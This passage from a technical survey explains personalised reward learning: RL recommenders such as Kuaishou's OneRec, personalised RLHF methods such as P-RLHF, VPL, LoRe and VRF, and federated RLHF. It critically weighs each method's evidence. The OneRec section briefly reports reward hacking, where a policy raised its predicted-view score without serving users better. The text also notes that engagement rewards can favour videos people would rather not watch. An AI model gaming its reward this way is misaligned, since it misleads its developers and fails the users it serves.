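Such a system optimises whatever its reward measures, usually clicks or viewing time, both of which misled YouTube. *MTRec* (2025) points out that negative signals can mislead too. For example, a user may skip a video they would otherwise enjoy because they have already seen it on another site.

These errors are systematic, so collecting more clicks does not remove them. An attractive headline, for example, misleads many readers in the same direction. Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse, because a bad recommendation also changes the state the system uses to choose the next one.

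One response is to judge long stretches of behaviour instead of single clicks. Xue and colleagues present PrefRec as a way for people to do this. A person compares two records of user activity, such as one in which visits become more frequent and another in which they tail off, and picks the better one. The system then fits a reward r to these choices:

P(record 1 preferred) = σ(total of r over record 1 − total of r over record 2)

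This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to whole records. It lets the system estimate how much each recommendation contributed, even though no one has judged the recommendations individually.

In the experiments, however, Xue and colleagues used a program instead of people to make the comparisons. For each of 20,000 pairs, the program picked the record with more engagement. The data came from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform. The program scored each visit against that user's own average. A visit with 25 requests for videos scores 2 for someone who averages 10 per visit, but 0 for someone who averages 50. This keeps heavy users from setting the standard for a good visit.

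PrefRec beat the best of seven other training algorithms by 21% on the length of visits and 55% on their frequency. These figures are estimates from past records, not results from a live test. The evaluation also used the same engagement scores as the program that made the comparisons, so the results suggest that PrefRec is good at optimising engagement, but not that it recovers what human judges would have preferred.

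*MTRec* tries to infer users' satisfaction from their ordinary behaviour. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain someone's actions. The state is the user's history plus the item on the screen, and the actions are to respond positively or negatively. The method estimates the total future value of each action from many such records, then subtracts the value of what comes afterwards to get the "mental reward" of the action itself. Because moods and circumstances vary, it estimates a range of possible rewards for each action.

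The recommender then learns to predict the user's response and earn a high mental reward at the same time. A click can therefore count for less if the user's later behaviour suggests disappointment. All users share one mental reward function, and personalisation comes from each user's history.

*MTRec* reports that average viewing time rose by about 7% over a week when this reward was added to a live short-video recommender with tens of millions of daily users. In tests with eight existing recommenders on Amazon data, the reward usually improved the ranking of items only slightly, but it substantially raised an offline estimate of long-term engagement.

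There is little direct evidence that the inferred reward measures satisfaction. The developers say that checking it directly is almost impossible, because nobody has recorded how users felt. They instead report indirect signs, such as the estimated reward falling over the first ten steps of a session, as it would if people were getting tired. Longer viewing isn't decisive evidence either, since watch time is one of the signals that may not reflect satisfaction. The method also assumes that people act to maximise their own satisfaction, so someone who keeps watching videos that make them miserable would look satisfied. Survey answers kept out of training, like the ratings YouTube holds back, would make a better test.

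*RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to recommend films and other items in a chat. The reward combined time spent on a response, the change in the user's mood after a recommendation, and how closely the item matched the request. The model's only information about the user was the conversation so far.

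The right item appeared among the top five recommendations in 56% of cases on one dataset, up from 42%, and in 53% on another, up from 39%. "Satisfaction" rose by 17% and 16%. But the users in training were simulated, the time spent was emulated, and the satisfaction score combined engagement and mood, which were both already part of the reward. A model usually improves on a measure it was trained on, so the satisfaction figures are very weak evidence about real people's satisfaction.

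### OneRec

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has tested a version of RLHF on a much larger scale. Large recommenders usually narrow the candidates in several stages, with a different model at each stage, but Kuaishou's OneRec generates its recommendations with a single model. Each video has three codes, each drawn from a set of 8,192, and the model produces them one after another, much as a language model produces words. The recommended videos correspond to a language model's written answer, so methods such as DPO are easy to adapt.

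Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, but a user who opens the app gets only one list of videos, so nobody compares two lists. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates these pairs using a reward model, which learns from past behaviour to predict how a given user will respond to a list, including watching, liking and following. For 1% of the training examples, OneRec generates 128 lists for the user and scores them with the reward model. The list with the highest score becomes the chosen answer, and the list with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.

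In a live test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, OneRec raised total watch time over the existing system by 1.21% without training against a reward model and by 1.68% with it. In offline tests, the reward model's estimate of the chance of a like for the best list OneRec generated rose from 6.6% to 12.0%, yet Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the live system was weak on likes. A policy trained against a reward model should get high scores from it, so the live figures are more trustworthy.

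A few months later, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and introduced a new reward, the P-Score. Engineers had previously combined predicted clicks, likes, watch time and other behaviour using weights they set by hand. A neural network now computes the P-Score from these predictions and information about the user, so a predicted like can count more for one person than for another. Engineers still decide how heavily each kind of behaviour counts when they train the network.

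For a sample of users, OneRec generates 512 videos each and gives every video an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the user's average reward) / the standard deviation of the user's rewards

Rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes videos with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The method is a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization in which each group is a set of videos for one user. It compares each video only with others for the same user, so a user whose scores are all high does not dominate training.

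Kuaishou compared two versions of OneRec with its existing system for a week. In one, the trained model chose the videos alone. In the other, the reward model picked from the videos that OneRec generated. These are the results for the main app:

| Change from the existing system | OneRec alone | With selection by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
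| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

Only the second version of the system achieved the significant gains on all measures of interaction that the *OneRec Technical Report* announces. The trained policy on its own roughly matched the old system on time spent and did worse on likes, follows and comments. The personal reward seems to have been more useful for choosing among finished candidates than for training the model that produced them.

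The report also describes "slight reward hacking", in which the policy scored well without serving users better. In an experiment that rewarded only the predicted chance of a view, one change to the training raised that prediction by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%.

The reward also mixes the company's preferences with the user's predicted ones. OneRec tended to show more videos from "viral content farms", which recycle other people's clips. Kuaishou therefore cut the reward for these videos once they passed a set share of recommendations. This reduced their exposure by 9.6% and may well have been good for the platform.

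The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that takes rewards directly from users' behaviour. It compares the time a person spends on a video with the time they spent on earlier videos of similar length. Watching 40 seconds of a one-minute video is a poor result for Ana, who normally finishes such videos, but an excellent one for Ben, who normally gives up after 10 seconds. Videos in the top quarter of a person's scores get a reward of +1, those the person marks with "dislike" get −1, and the rest have no effect.

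Kuaishou tested this reward and the earlier reward model on the new version of OneRec. Both did better than the first version, but in different ways:

| Change from the first OneRec (main app) | Reward model | Direct feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% |

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* attributes this to how the rewards are defined. The reward model combines many kinds of behaviour, while the direct reward depends mainly on viewing time. Neither column measures how happy users were.

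The report's claim that direct feedback avoids reward hacking because it reflects real preferences is only partly right. Direct feedback removes one source of error, because there is no longer a reward model whose wrong predictions the policy can exploit. But a policy can still learn to hold people's attention with videos they would rather not have watched. The "dislike" button identifies some of these videos, but only when people press it.

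The new version increased engagement but disadvantaged people who post videos. When it handled every request in a test group, comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 45%.

Other companies have adopted similar methods. *ReAlign* (2026) describes versions for shopping search and advertising. *GenRec* (2026) reports a test on the homepage of the online retailer JD, where a generative recommender raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. With an added reinforcement learning step, the gains were 9.5% and 8.7%. A purchase takes more commitment than a click, so the rise in transactions is better evidence that people saw things they wanted, although shoppers can also regret purchases.

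## A reward for each user, learned from pooled data

Developers of language models can copy the recommenders' approach by learning a few numbers for each user and everything else from all users' data together. Pooling the data reduces how much feedback each user has to give. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons to train, far more than most people would answer. In their tests, a reward model trained only on one user's feedback needed about 25 times as much of it to match a model that also used other people's feedback.

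Unlike a film service, which has a fixed catalogue, a chatbot writes new answers, so a personal reward for a chatbot has to score text that nobody has rated before.

### An embedding for each user

The most direct method is to learn the user's numbers and the language model at the same time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call their version P-RLHF. It stores a block of numbers for each user, called an embedding, and puts it in front of the prompt, where the model processes it like ten extra words. For user i the embedding is

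eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

where e₀ is common to everybody and oᵢ is the user's personal offset. A new user has no offset yet, so the model uses e₀ alone.

Training applies the DPO loss to each comparison twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with the common one:

loss = α × (DPO loss with eᵢ) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with e₀)

With α at 0.5, half the training effort goes into answers that suit the individual and half into a sensible default for strangers.

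A version with fewer parameters builds each user's embedding as a weighted combination of K shared embeddings, so each user needs only K weights. With 1,500 users and K = 10, the system learns 10 shared embeddings and 15,000 weights instead of 1,500 separate embeddings.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on ten annotators from the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries. They replaced the annotators' real choices with a rule under which seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty summary is the best possible answer for someone who always wants the shorter one. The result shows that the model learned opposite preferences from the same pool of data. It also shows that a policy can go far beyond the comparisons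 it learned from, since a real person who prefers the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

In a second test, GPT-4 simulated six users with different preferences, such as for concise or detailed answers. P-RLHF's answers beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO 91% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also won 70% of the time against a model whose prompt stated the user's preference, although P-RLHF had to infer the preference from comparisons.

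The third test used real people's feedback from PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated the answers and described themselves and their preferences. On 76 examples from 20 of these users, different versions of P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, even though both models had the users' self-descriptions. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4o did the judging and a tie counted as a win for both models, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. A version of P-RLHF without the self-descriptions won 51% of comparisons on the same 20 users but 65% on a larger sample of 70, which suggests that the smaller test was too noisy to rank the versions.

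### Inferring a hidden variable

P-RLHF has to train an offset for each user, so someone who arrives after training gets the default answers unless they describe themselves. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to work out a new user's numbers from a few comparisons.

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) assumes that a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers, accounts for the differences between users. A network called the encoder takes several comparisons from one person and produces a bell curve for each number in z, with a mean (the best guess) and a spread (how unsure the guess is). The reward model then scores answers using z as an extra input. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

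average of log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry objective. In the second, q is the encoder's estimate for this user and p is a standard bell curve centred on zero, which is the same for every user. The penalty discourages strong estimates based on little evidence. The only additional data the method needs is a record of which answers came from the same person.

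One policy can then serve all users by taking z as an input too. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different users, which made such a policy hard to train. They replaced each outcome's reward with the probability that the user would prefer it to other outcomes in the data, which lies between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count computed separately for each user, so a majority can't outvote anyone.

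For language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated users who judged answers by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The encoder received between two and eight comparisons per user. With two types of user, a reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 75% of choices correctly, against 50% for a shared reward. With four types, it predicted 61%, against 53%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so with two types the shared reward could hardly do better than chance. The tests show that VPL can distinguish very different users, but the gain would be smaller on ordinary data, where people agree on many answers.

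### When the variable stops carrying information

If VPL's encoder gives every user the same standard normal distribution, the KL penalty falls to zero. The reward model can then use only the text, so it becomes a shared reward. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this often happens. They give two reasons. Early in training, z is noisy, so the reward model learns to ignore it. A powerful reward model can also explain most choices from the prompt and answers alone, so training does little to make z useful.

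To detect the collapse, they swap the chosen and rejected answers in each of Ana's comparisons and give the result to the encoder. The swapped data represents a user with the opposite tastes who has supplied just as much evidence, so in a working model the means change sign and the spreads stay the same. In a collapsed model, the means stay the same too.

Their repair, Swap-guided Preference Learning, adds this test to the training loss:

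penalty = ½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

μ and ℓ are the means and the logarithms of the squared spreads for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are the same quantities for the invented user, and η sets the balance between the two parts of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part of the penalty is therefore 1 if the swap leaves the encoder's output unchanged and 0 if it exactly reverses the means.

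Two other changes support this one. A series of transformations lets the distribution of z be more complicated than a bell curve, while keeping the information that reverses under a swap separate from the information that doesn't. The reward model also relies more on z when the user's answers give a clear signal.

Kim and Kim compared the methods on simulated users. In the simple "Pets" data, two types of user disagree only about whether cats or dogs are better. The other two datasets use criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. These are the accuracies with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open language model:

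| Simulated users | Shared reward | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, two types | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two criteria | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four criteria | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four criteria, VPL's variable z collapsed at every penalty strength tested, and VPL was no more accurate than a shared reward. On the Pets data, VPL scored 99.7% with a smaller Llama model but only 75.3% with this larger model, which is consistent with the explanation that powerful reward models learn to ignore z.

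Preventing collapse isn't enough, because a variable can carry information about users that does little to predict their choices. With two criteria, 91% of the numbers in VPL's variable still varied between users, but its accuracy was barely higher than the shared reward's. Even the repaired method gained only about one point in that setting.

### Reward factorisation

VPL's reward model can combine z with the text in any way it likes. Reward factorisation restricts the combination to a weighted sum:

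rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ · φ(x, y) = wᵤ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵤₖφₖ(x, y)

Each φ is a basis reward that all users share. One might score answers for detail and another for friendliness. Each user u has their own weights wᵤ.

This is matrix factorisation, with a prompt and its answer in place of a film, and φ(x, y) in place of the film's stored list of numbers. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula and explain that a language model has too many possible answers to store a list for each. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible answers just ten pieces long. LoRe therefore uses a network to compute the numbers from the text. In the experiments, this network was an existing reward model with its last layer replaced to produce several scores instead of one. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss for wᵤ · φ over all users' comparisons, much as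 BPR does for purchases.

For a new user, the system fits only the weights, as recommenders do. Suppose there are two basis rewards, detail and friendliness, and LoRe's rule that the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Carla has made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Detail (chosen minus rejected) | Friendliness (chosen minus rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 |

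She picked the more detailed answer twice and the friendlier one once. If her weight on detail is w, the reward gaps for her three choices are 3w − 1, 3w − 2 and 2 − 3w. With equal weights, the gaps are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the probability of all three choices is 0.62 × 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.15. If she cared only about detail, it would be 0.17. The probability is highest, at 0.19, when w = 0.8, so her estimated weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for friendliness.

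The system can now predict her reaction to answers on any subject. If answer A scores 3 for detail and 0 for friendliness, and answer B the reverse, A's reward is 2.4 and B's is 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an 86% chance that she prefers A. Three comparisons are too few to trust this figure, but fitting a whole reward model would take far more.

PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. A single basis reward for length can then serve both people who like long answers and people who like short ones, whereas LoRe needs a separate basis reward for each group.

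PReF also chooses which comparisons to show, picking the pair whose predicted reward gap varies most across the weights the user might plausibly have. Asking Carla about two answers that differ by +1 on both detail and friendliness wouldn't help PReF learn her weights, since the gap is 1 whatever they are. The gap between answers A and B could be anything from −3 to 3. On simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

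PReF can answer a user by having a language model write several candidates and choosing the one with the highest personal reward. The language model needs no further training, so PReF can also work with models whose weights are secret.

Many different sets of basis rewards and weights give the same predictions, so the learned basis rewards may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. But when Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their learned basis rewards, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resembled traits they had given their simulated users.

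They also ran one of the few tests in which real people judged the personalised answers. Each of 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of answers, and the system learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This result is encouraging because the basis rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers didn't see answers adapted with a shared reward, so some of the gain may have come from improvements that anybody would like.

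### Two teams, two answers

Bose and colleagues reported large gains for LoRe over a shared reward. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, later tested LoRe on the same three datasets alongside their own method, VRF. The first dataset contains simulated users, each of whom mostly follows one of ten existing reward models. The other two contain real people's choices. The figures are the average accuracy for users in the training data and new users:

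| Data | Shared (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Shared (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) | VRF (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

On PRISM, LoRe led by 8.5 points in the first test but had no lead in the second. Bose and colleagues trained one new layer on top of an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a much smaller language model. This might explain part of the discrepancy, but nobody has shown that it does. Each team also found that its own method performed best. The measured benefit of a personal reward for real users therefore ranges from nothing to nearly nine points, depending on who ran the test and how.

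PRISM is a hard case because it has little data per person. In Bose and colleagues' split, each user had about four comparisons to learn from, compared with 50 for each new user in the TL;DR test.

VRF combines factorisation with VPL's idea of estimating how uncertain each conclusion is. Every comparison a user makes yields a bell curve for where their tastes lie, and VRF combines the curves by giving more weight to the narrower ones:

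μᵤ = Σ(μᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

If one comparison gives an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 3 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.4. Each basis reward also has a bell curve, and the rewards whose curves are closest to the user's get the largest weights. Fitting the weights takes a single pass through the network and about 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with roughly 80 to 110 milliseconds for LoRe and PReF.

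VRF also makes less confident predictions when the reward gap between two options varies across a user's basis rewards. It divides the predicted gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of those individual gaps. In Carla's choice between A and B, A scores 3 higher on detail and B scores 3 higher on friendliness, so s² is 5.76 with her weights. The predicted gap shrinks from 1.8 to 1.0, and the predicted chance that she prefers A falls from 86% to 73%.

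This caution seems to make the predicted probabilities more reliable. On PRISM, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual choices was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for a shared reward. A recommender or chatbot could use such probabilities to decide when to ask the user another question, even if they only slightly improve its best guess.

All these versions can only build a new user's reward by mixing basis rewards learned from other people's feedback. If nobody in the pool cared whether answers cited their sources, there may be no basis reward for citing them. In that case, adjusting a new user's weights can't capture that preference, however many comparisons the user provides.

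### Describing the user in words

A list of weights is hard for the user to check. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a short written summary. In its method, PLUS, one language model summarises the user's past conversations, and the reward model takes the summary as an input when it scores an answer.

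An ordinary language model can write such summaries without training, but they tend to record what the user talked about instead of what kind of answer the user likes. This doesn't help when the topic changes. PLUS trains the summariser with reinforcement learning, and its reward is

log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))

A summary scores −0.11 if it leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if it is useless and leaves the probability at 0.5. The summariser therefore learns to write whatever helps to predict choices. Training alternates between the two models, so the reward model also learns to use the summaries better.

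Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on simulated users and on 1,000 real PRISM participants. They report that it made the reward model 11% to 77% more accurate than a shared reward. These gains are relative, so 77% would mean going from 56% accuracy to 99%, which is possible only on data designed to make a shared reward fail. Giving the reward model the user's whole history instead of a summary worked less well when the conversation moved to a new topic.

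Another language model can use the summaries without any extra training. When Nam and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o, its answers beat its default answers 72% of the time. Users can also read a summary and correct it, which they can't do with an embedding.

LinkedIn has tried a similar approach in its recommender. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to summarise what it knows about each user, and reports that adding the summaries to the candidate retrieval stage raised recall in the top ten results by 3%. In tests on past records, the summaries also raised predicted click rates, including for people who had never stated any preferences. Twenty LinkedIn employees gave the summaries average scores of about 4 for quality and accuracy, but they were experts checking the text, not users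 judging their own profiles.

### Mixing trained policies

A personal reward still has to change what the model writes. Training a separate policy for every user would be very expensive. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one policy for each objective and merges them to suit the user:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Each θₖ is the full set of weights of a policy trained on objective k, and the user's preferences determine w₁, w₂ and so on. FedAvg averages models in the same way, but to produce one model for everybody.

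The objectives come from three dimensions: the level of expertise, the amount of information and the style. Each has two opposite settings, such as concise or informative. Six policies, one for each setting, can therefore cover all eight combinations.

GPT-4 provided the comparisons, so the data consist of its choices when told to prefer, for example, concise answers. Jang and colleagues report that splitting preferences into dimensions achieved personalised alignment, which strong single-objective baselines did not.

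The user has to say which settings they want, and the developer has to choose the dimensions in advance. Bose and colleagues suggest that reward factorisation could remove both requirements. A developer would train one policy for each learned basis reward, estimate the user's weights from their comparisons, and use those weights to mix the policies. Carla would then get a mixture of 80% the detailed policy and 20% the friendly one without having to describe her tastes. Li and colleagues object that this requires training and storing several language models, whereas P-RLHF needs only one model and a small embedding per user.

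### Robots, images and exoskeletons

Poddar and colleagues also tested VPL on simulated robots with simulated users. One robot had to move a bowl to whichever of five places its user preferred. In a maze, a robot trained on a shared reward went to a spot that none of its users wanted. With VPL, it inferred each user's goal from a few comparisons and did about as well as a system that had been told the goal. Choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number it needed.

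Robots can also learn from pooled data about other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new one after a few more comparisons. This cut the feedback needed for simulated manipulation tasks by a factor of 20, which made it practical to train robots with real people's feedback. The model learns from the earlier tasks how rewards for moving objects tend to work, so the person supplies only what is particular to the new task.

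Image generators can use the same kind of user embedding as chatbots. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang and colleagues, 2025) used a model that handles both pictures and text to turn a few of a person's comparisons into an embedding. It then used DPO to fine-tune the image generator Stable Cascade to take the embedding as an input. With as few as four comparisons from a new user, the fine-tuned generator's images beat the original's 76% of the time on average.

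Some devices can be personalised using only one person's answers. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that adjusted a motorised exoskeleton to suit its wearer. The wearer tried one gait after another and said which felt better, and the system was built on the assumption that similar gaits would feel similar. In one experiment, three people each tried 20 gaits with different step lengths, and the system selected a different length for each person. It didn't need anyone else's data because it was tuning only one or two features of the walk.

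## Keeping feedback on the user's device: FedRLHF

Methods such as P-RLHF and LoRe depend on a server that collects many people's feedback. Hospitals and banks may not be allowed to share such feedback, and some individuals would rather not. FedRLHF tries to let people benefit from each other's feedback while keeping each person's feedback on their own device. Recommender researchers had been training personal models in a similar way since 2019.

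### Federated recommenders

Matrix factorisation is easy to divide between phones and a server. Once the items' lists of numbers are known, the best list for a user depends only on that user's own history. Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System*, took advantage of this by keeping each user's list on the device and sharing only the items' lists. A round of training goes as follows:

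1. The server sends the current item lists to every device.
2. Each device calculates the user list that best fits its own user's history.
3. The device calculates a correction to each item's list and sends the corrections to the server.
4. The server adds up the corrections from all devices and adjusts the item lists.

The correction from user u for item i is

f(u, i) = c × (p − xᵤ · yᵢ) × xᵤ

Here xᵤ is the user's list, yᵢ is the item's list, and p is 1 if the user watched the item and 0 if not. The weight c is larger for items the user watched, because not watching something is only weak evidence of dislike.

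Suppose the motor-racing documentary has the list (0.5, 0.5), for action and factual content. Ana's list is (0.2, 0.8) and Ben's is (0.8, 0.2), so the prediction for both is 0.5. Ana watched the film, and with c = 2 her phone sends 2 × 0.5 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.8). Ben didn't watch it, and with c = 1 his phone sends −0.5 × (0.8, 0.2) = (−0.4, −0.1). The corrections add up to (−0.2, 0.7), and a small step in that direction changes the film's list to (0.48, 0.57). The film now counts as slightly more factual, and neither phone has sent its viewing history. (Ana's correction is always a multiple of her private list, though, so leaving the list on her phone doesn't guarantee that it stays secret.)

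Ammad-ud-din and colleagues compared this method with ordinary matrix factorisation on pooled data, using about a million MovieLens film ratings converted into records of who had watched what. Of the top ten films recommended to each user, 29.9% were correct with the federated version and 30.1% with the pooled one. On data from a video service, the figures were 9.14% and 9.16%. A close match is expected, because the sum of the corrections is exactly what a central server would compute from everybody's data. FedAvg does not guarantee this, because its clients train for several steps before the server averages their models.

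Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Personalization on Federated Recommendation*, went further and let the items' lists differ between users too, because people may disagree about which items are alike. In their system, PFedRec, each device trains a small private network that turns an item's list into a score, then fine-tunes the item lists to work well with that network. The device uses its version of the lists for its own recommendations and sends a copy to the server, which averages the copies to start the next round. The private network never leaves the device. In the experiments it had a single layer, so its weights played the same role as the user's list in matrix factorisation.

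For each user, Zhang and colleagues hid one item and checked whether the system put it in the top ten:

| Data | Pooled matrix factorisation | Federated matrix factorisation | PFedRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | 64.4% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 68.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Last.fm music | 82.7% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Amazon video | 46.7% | 59.7% | 60.1% |

PFedRec clearly helped on the MovieLens film data but made little difference elsewhere. The low pooled figure for Amazon probably reflects a weak baseline, since a different pooled method scored 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MovieLens users benefit more because they supplied more data. This fits the Amazon users, who average eight interactions each, but not the Last.fm users, who average 116, slightly more than those in the smaller MovieLens set.

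They also tested whether the item lists had become personal by giving each user's private network either the user's own lists, the common lists from the server, or those of a randomly chosen other user. Recommendations were best with the user's own lists and worst with another user's. If the lists had been much the same for everyone, swapping them would have made little difference.

The clients in a federated system can also be platforms that serve the same person, such as a social network and a shop, as in *FedSlate* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Each platform uses SlateQ, the method that estimates the long-term value of each item on a list. It sends its estimates to a central network, which combines them with the other platforms' estimates and returns revised values. The platforms don't exchange their records of what the user did.

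Deng and colleagues tested this on simulated users choosing between "chocolate", which is enjoyable now but lowers later satisfaction, and "kale", which has the opposite effects. With 100 candidate items, one platform reached its best reward, 1,107, after 2,340 rounds of simulated use. SlateQ alone took 3,400 rounds but reached a slightly higher reward of 1,115. A second platform, which couldn't observe its users' reactions, scored 1,102, while random recommendations scored 945. Sharing estimates therefore mainly helped the platform that had no feedback of its own. Both platforms serve the same person, so the system doesn't have to settle disagreements between people.

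### The case for FedRLHF

None of these recommenders uses RLHF. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025) set out to combine it with federated learning in *FedRLHF*. They argue that training a health assistant with ordinary RLHF would require gathering patients' data and feedback in one place, which could break privacy law and would expose patients if the data were stolen. The assistant would also tend to serve the average patient, although patients differ in their conditions and the treatment they want.

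The FedRLHF paper makes a similar objection to three earlier attempts to handle differences between users. Park and colleagues' personalised reward models and P-RLHF both need pooled feedback. Group Robust Preference Optimization also needs pooled data, and it protects groups without adapting to individuals.

This accurately describes how these methods were trained. But the objection is about where the data are kept, and a developer could move some of the data without giving up the model. P-RLHF's personal offset could in principle stay on the user's phone, as the user's list does in federated collaborative filtering. FedRLHF therefore needs to show both that it keeps feedback on the user's device and that it personalises well.

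### The algorithm

FedRLHF gives each client k its own reward:

Rₖ(s, a) = R⁰ₖ(s, a) + λ × Hₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state (such as a user's history) and a is the action (such as recommending a film). R⁰ₖ is an "intrinsic" reward from the task, Hₖ is the user's feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. If a recommendation has an intrinsic reward of 2 and the user's feedback on it is −1, its total reward is 1 when λ is 1, and 1.9 when λ is 0.1.

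The server starts with a set of policy weights, θ, and repeats these steps for T rounds:

1. It sends θ to all K clients, and each client replaces its own weights with θ.
2. The client acts according to this policy, collects feedback from its user and computes the rewards.
3. It adjusts its weights to raise the total expected reward. It repeats the last two steps τ times.
4. It sends the server the difference between its new weights and θ.
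5. The server adds the average of these differences to θ.

FedRLHF outputs a single θ, either from the last round or averaged over all rounds. The basic version weights every client equally, so someone who gives a lot of feedback doesn't automatically have more influence, unlike in the FedAvg example, where Ana had more influence than Ben.

This procedure is meant to maximise the average of the clients' expected rewards. If the clients face the same choices, this is equivalent to giving them all the same reward, the average of their personal rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben can watch a documentary, a thriller or a comedy, each with an intrinsic reward of 2, and λ is 1. Ana's feedback is +1 for the documentary and −1 for the thriller, and Ben's is the opposite. Both give the comedy +0.2.

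| Film | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Thriller | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Comedy | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A policy that cannot distinguish the two users gets the highest average by showing the comedy to both, although each would prefer another film. FedRLHF could do better if the state included information about the user.

### The convergence guarantee

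Fan and colleagues present a theorem limiting how far the resulting policy falls short of the best single policy for the average user:

expected shortfall ≤ (L / μT) × D + (G² + σ²) / (2μK) + (L / μ) × λHₘₐₓ

D is the initial shortfall. L limits how quickly the slope of the objective can change, and μ sets how steep the objective must be when the policy is far from the best. G is the steepest slope any client can have, σ² measures the noise in the clients' slope estimates, and Hₘₐₓ is the largest feedback a user can give.

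If L = 1, μ = 0.1, D = 5, G² + σ² = 2 and λHₘₐₓ = 0.1, the three terms are 0.5, 1 and 1 after 100 rounds with 10 clients. After 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, they are 0.05, 0.1 and 1. More rounds reduce the error from stopping early, and more clients reduce the error from noise, but neither reduces the error attributed to human feedback.

To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, Fan and colleagues allow each term a third of it. For the feedback term this requires

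λHₘₐₓ ≤ με / (3L)

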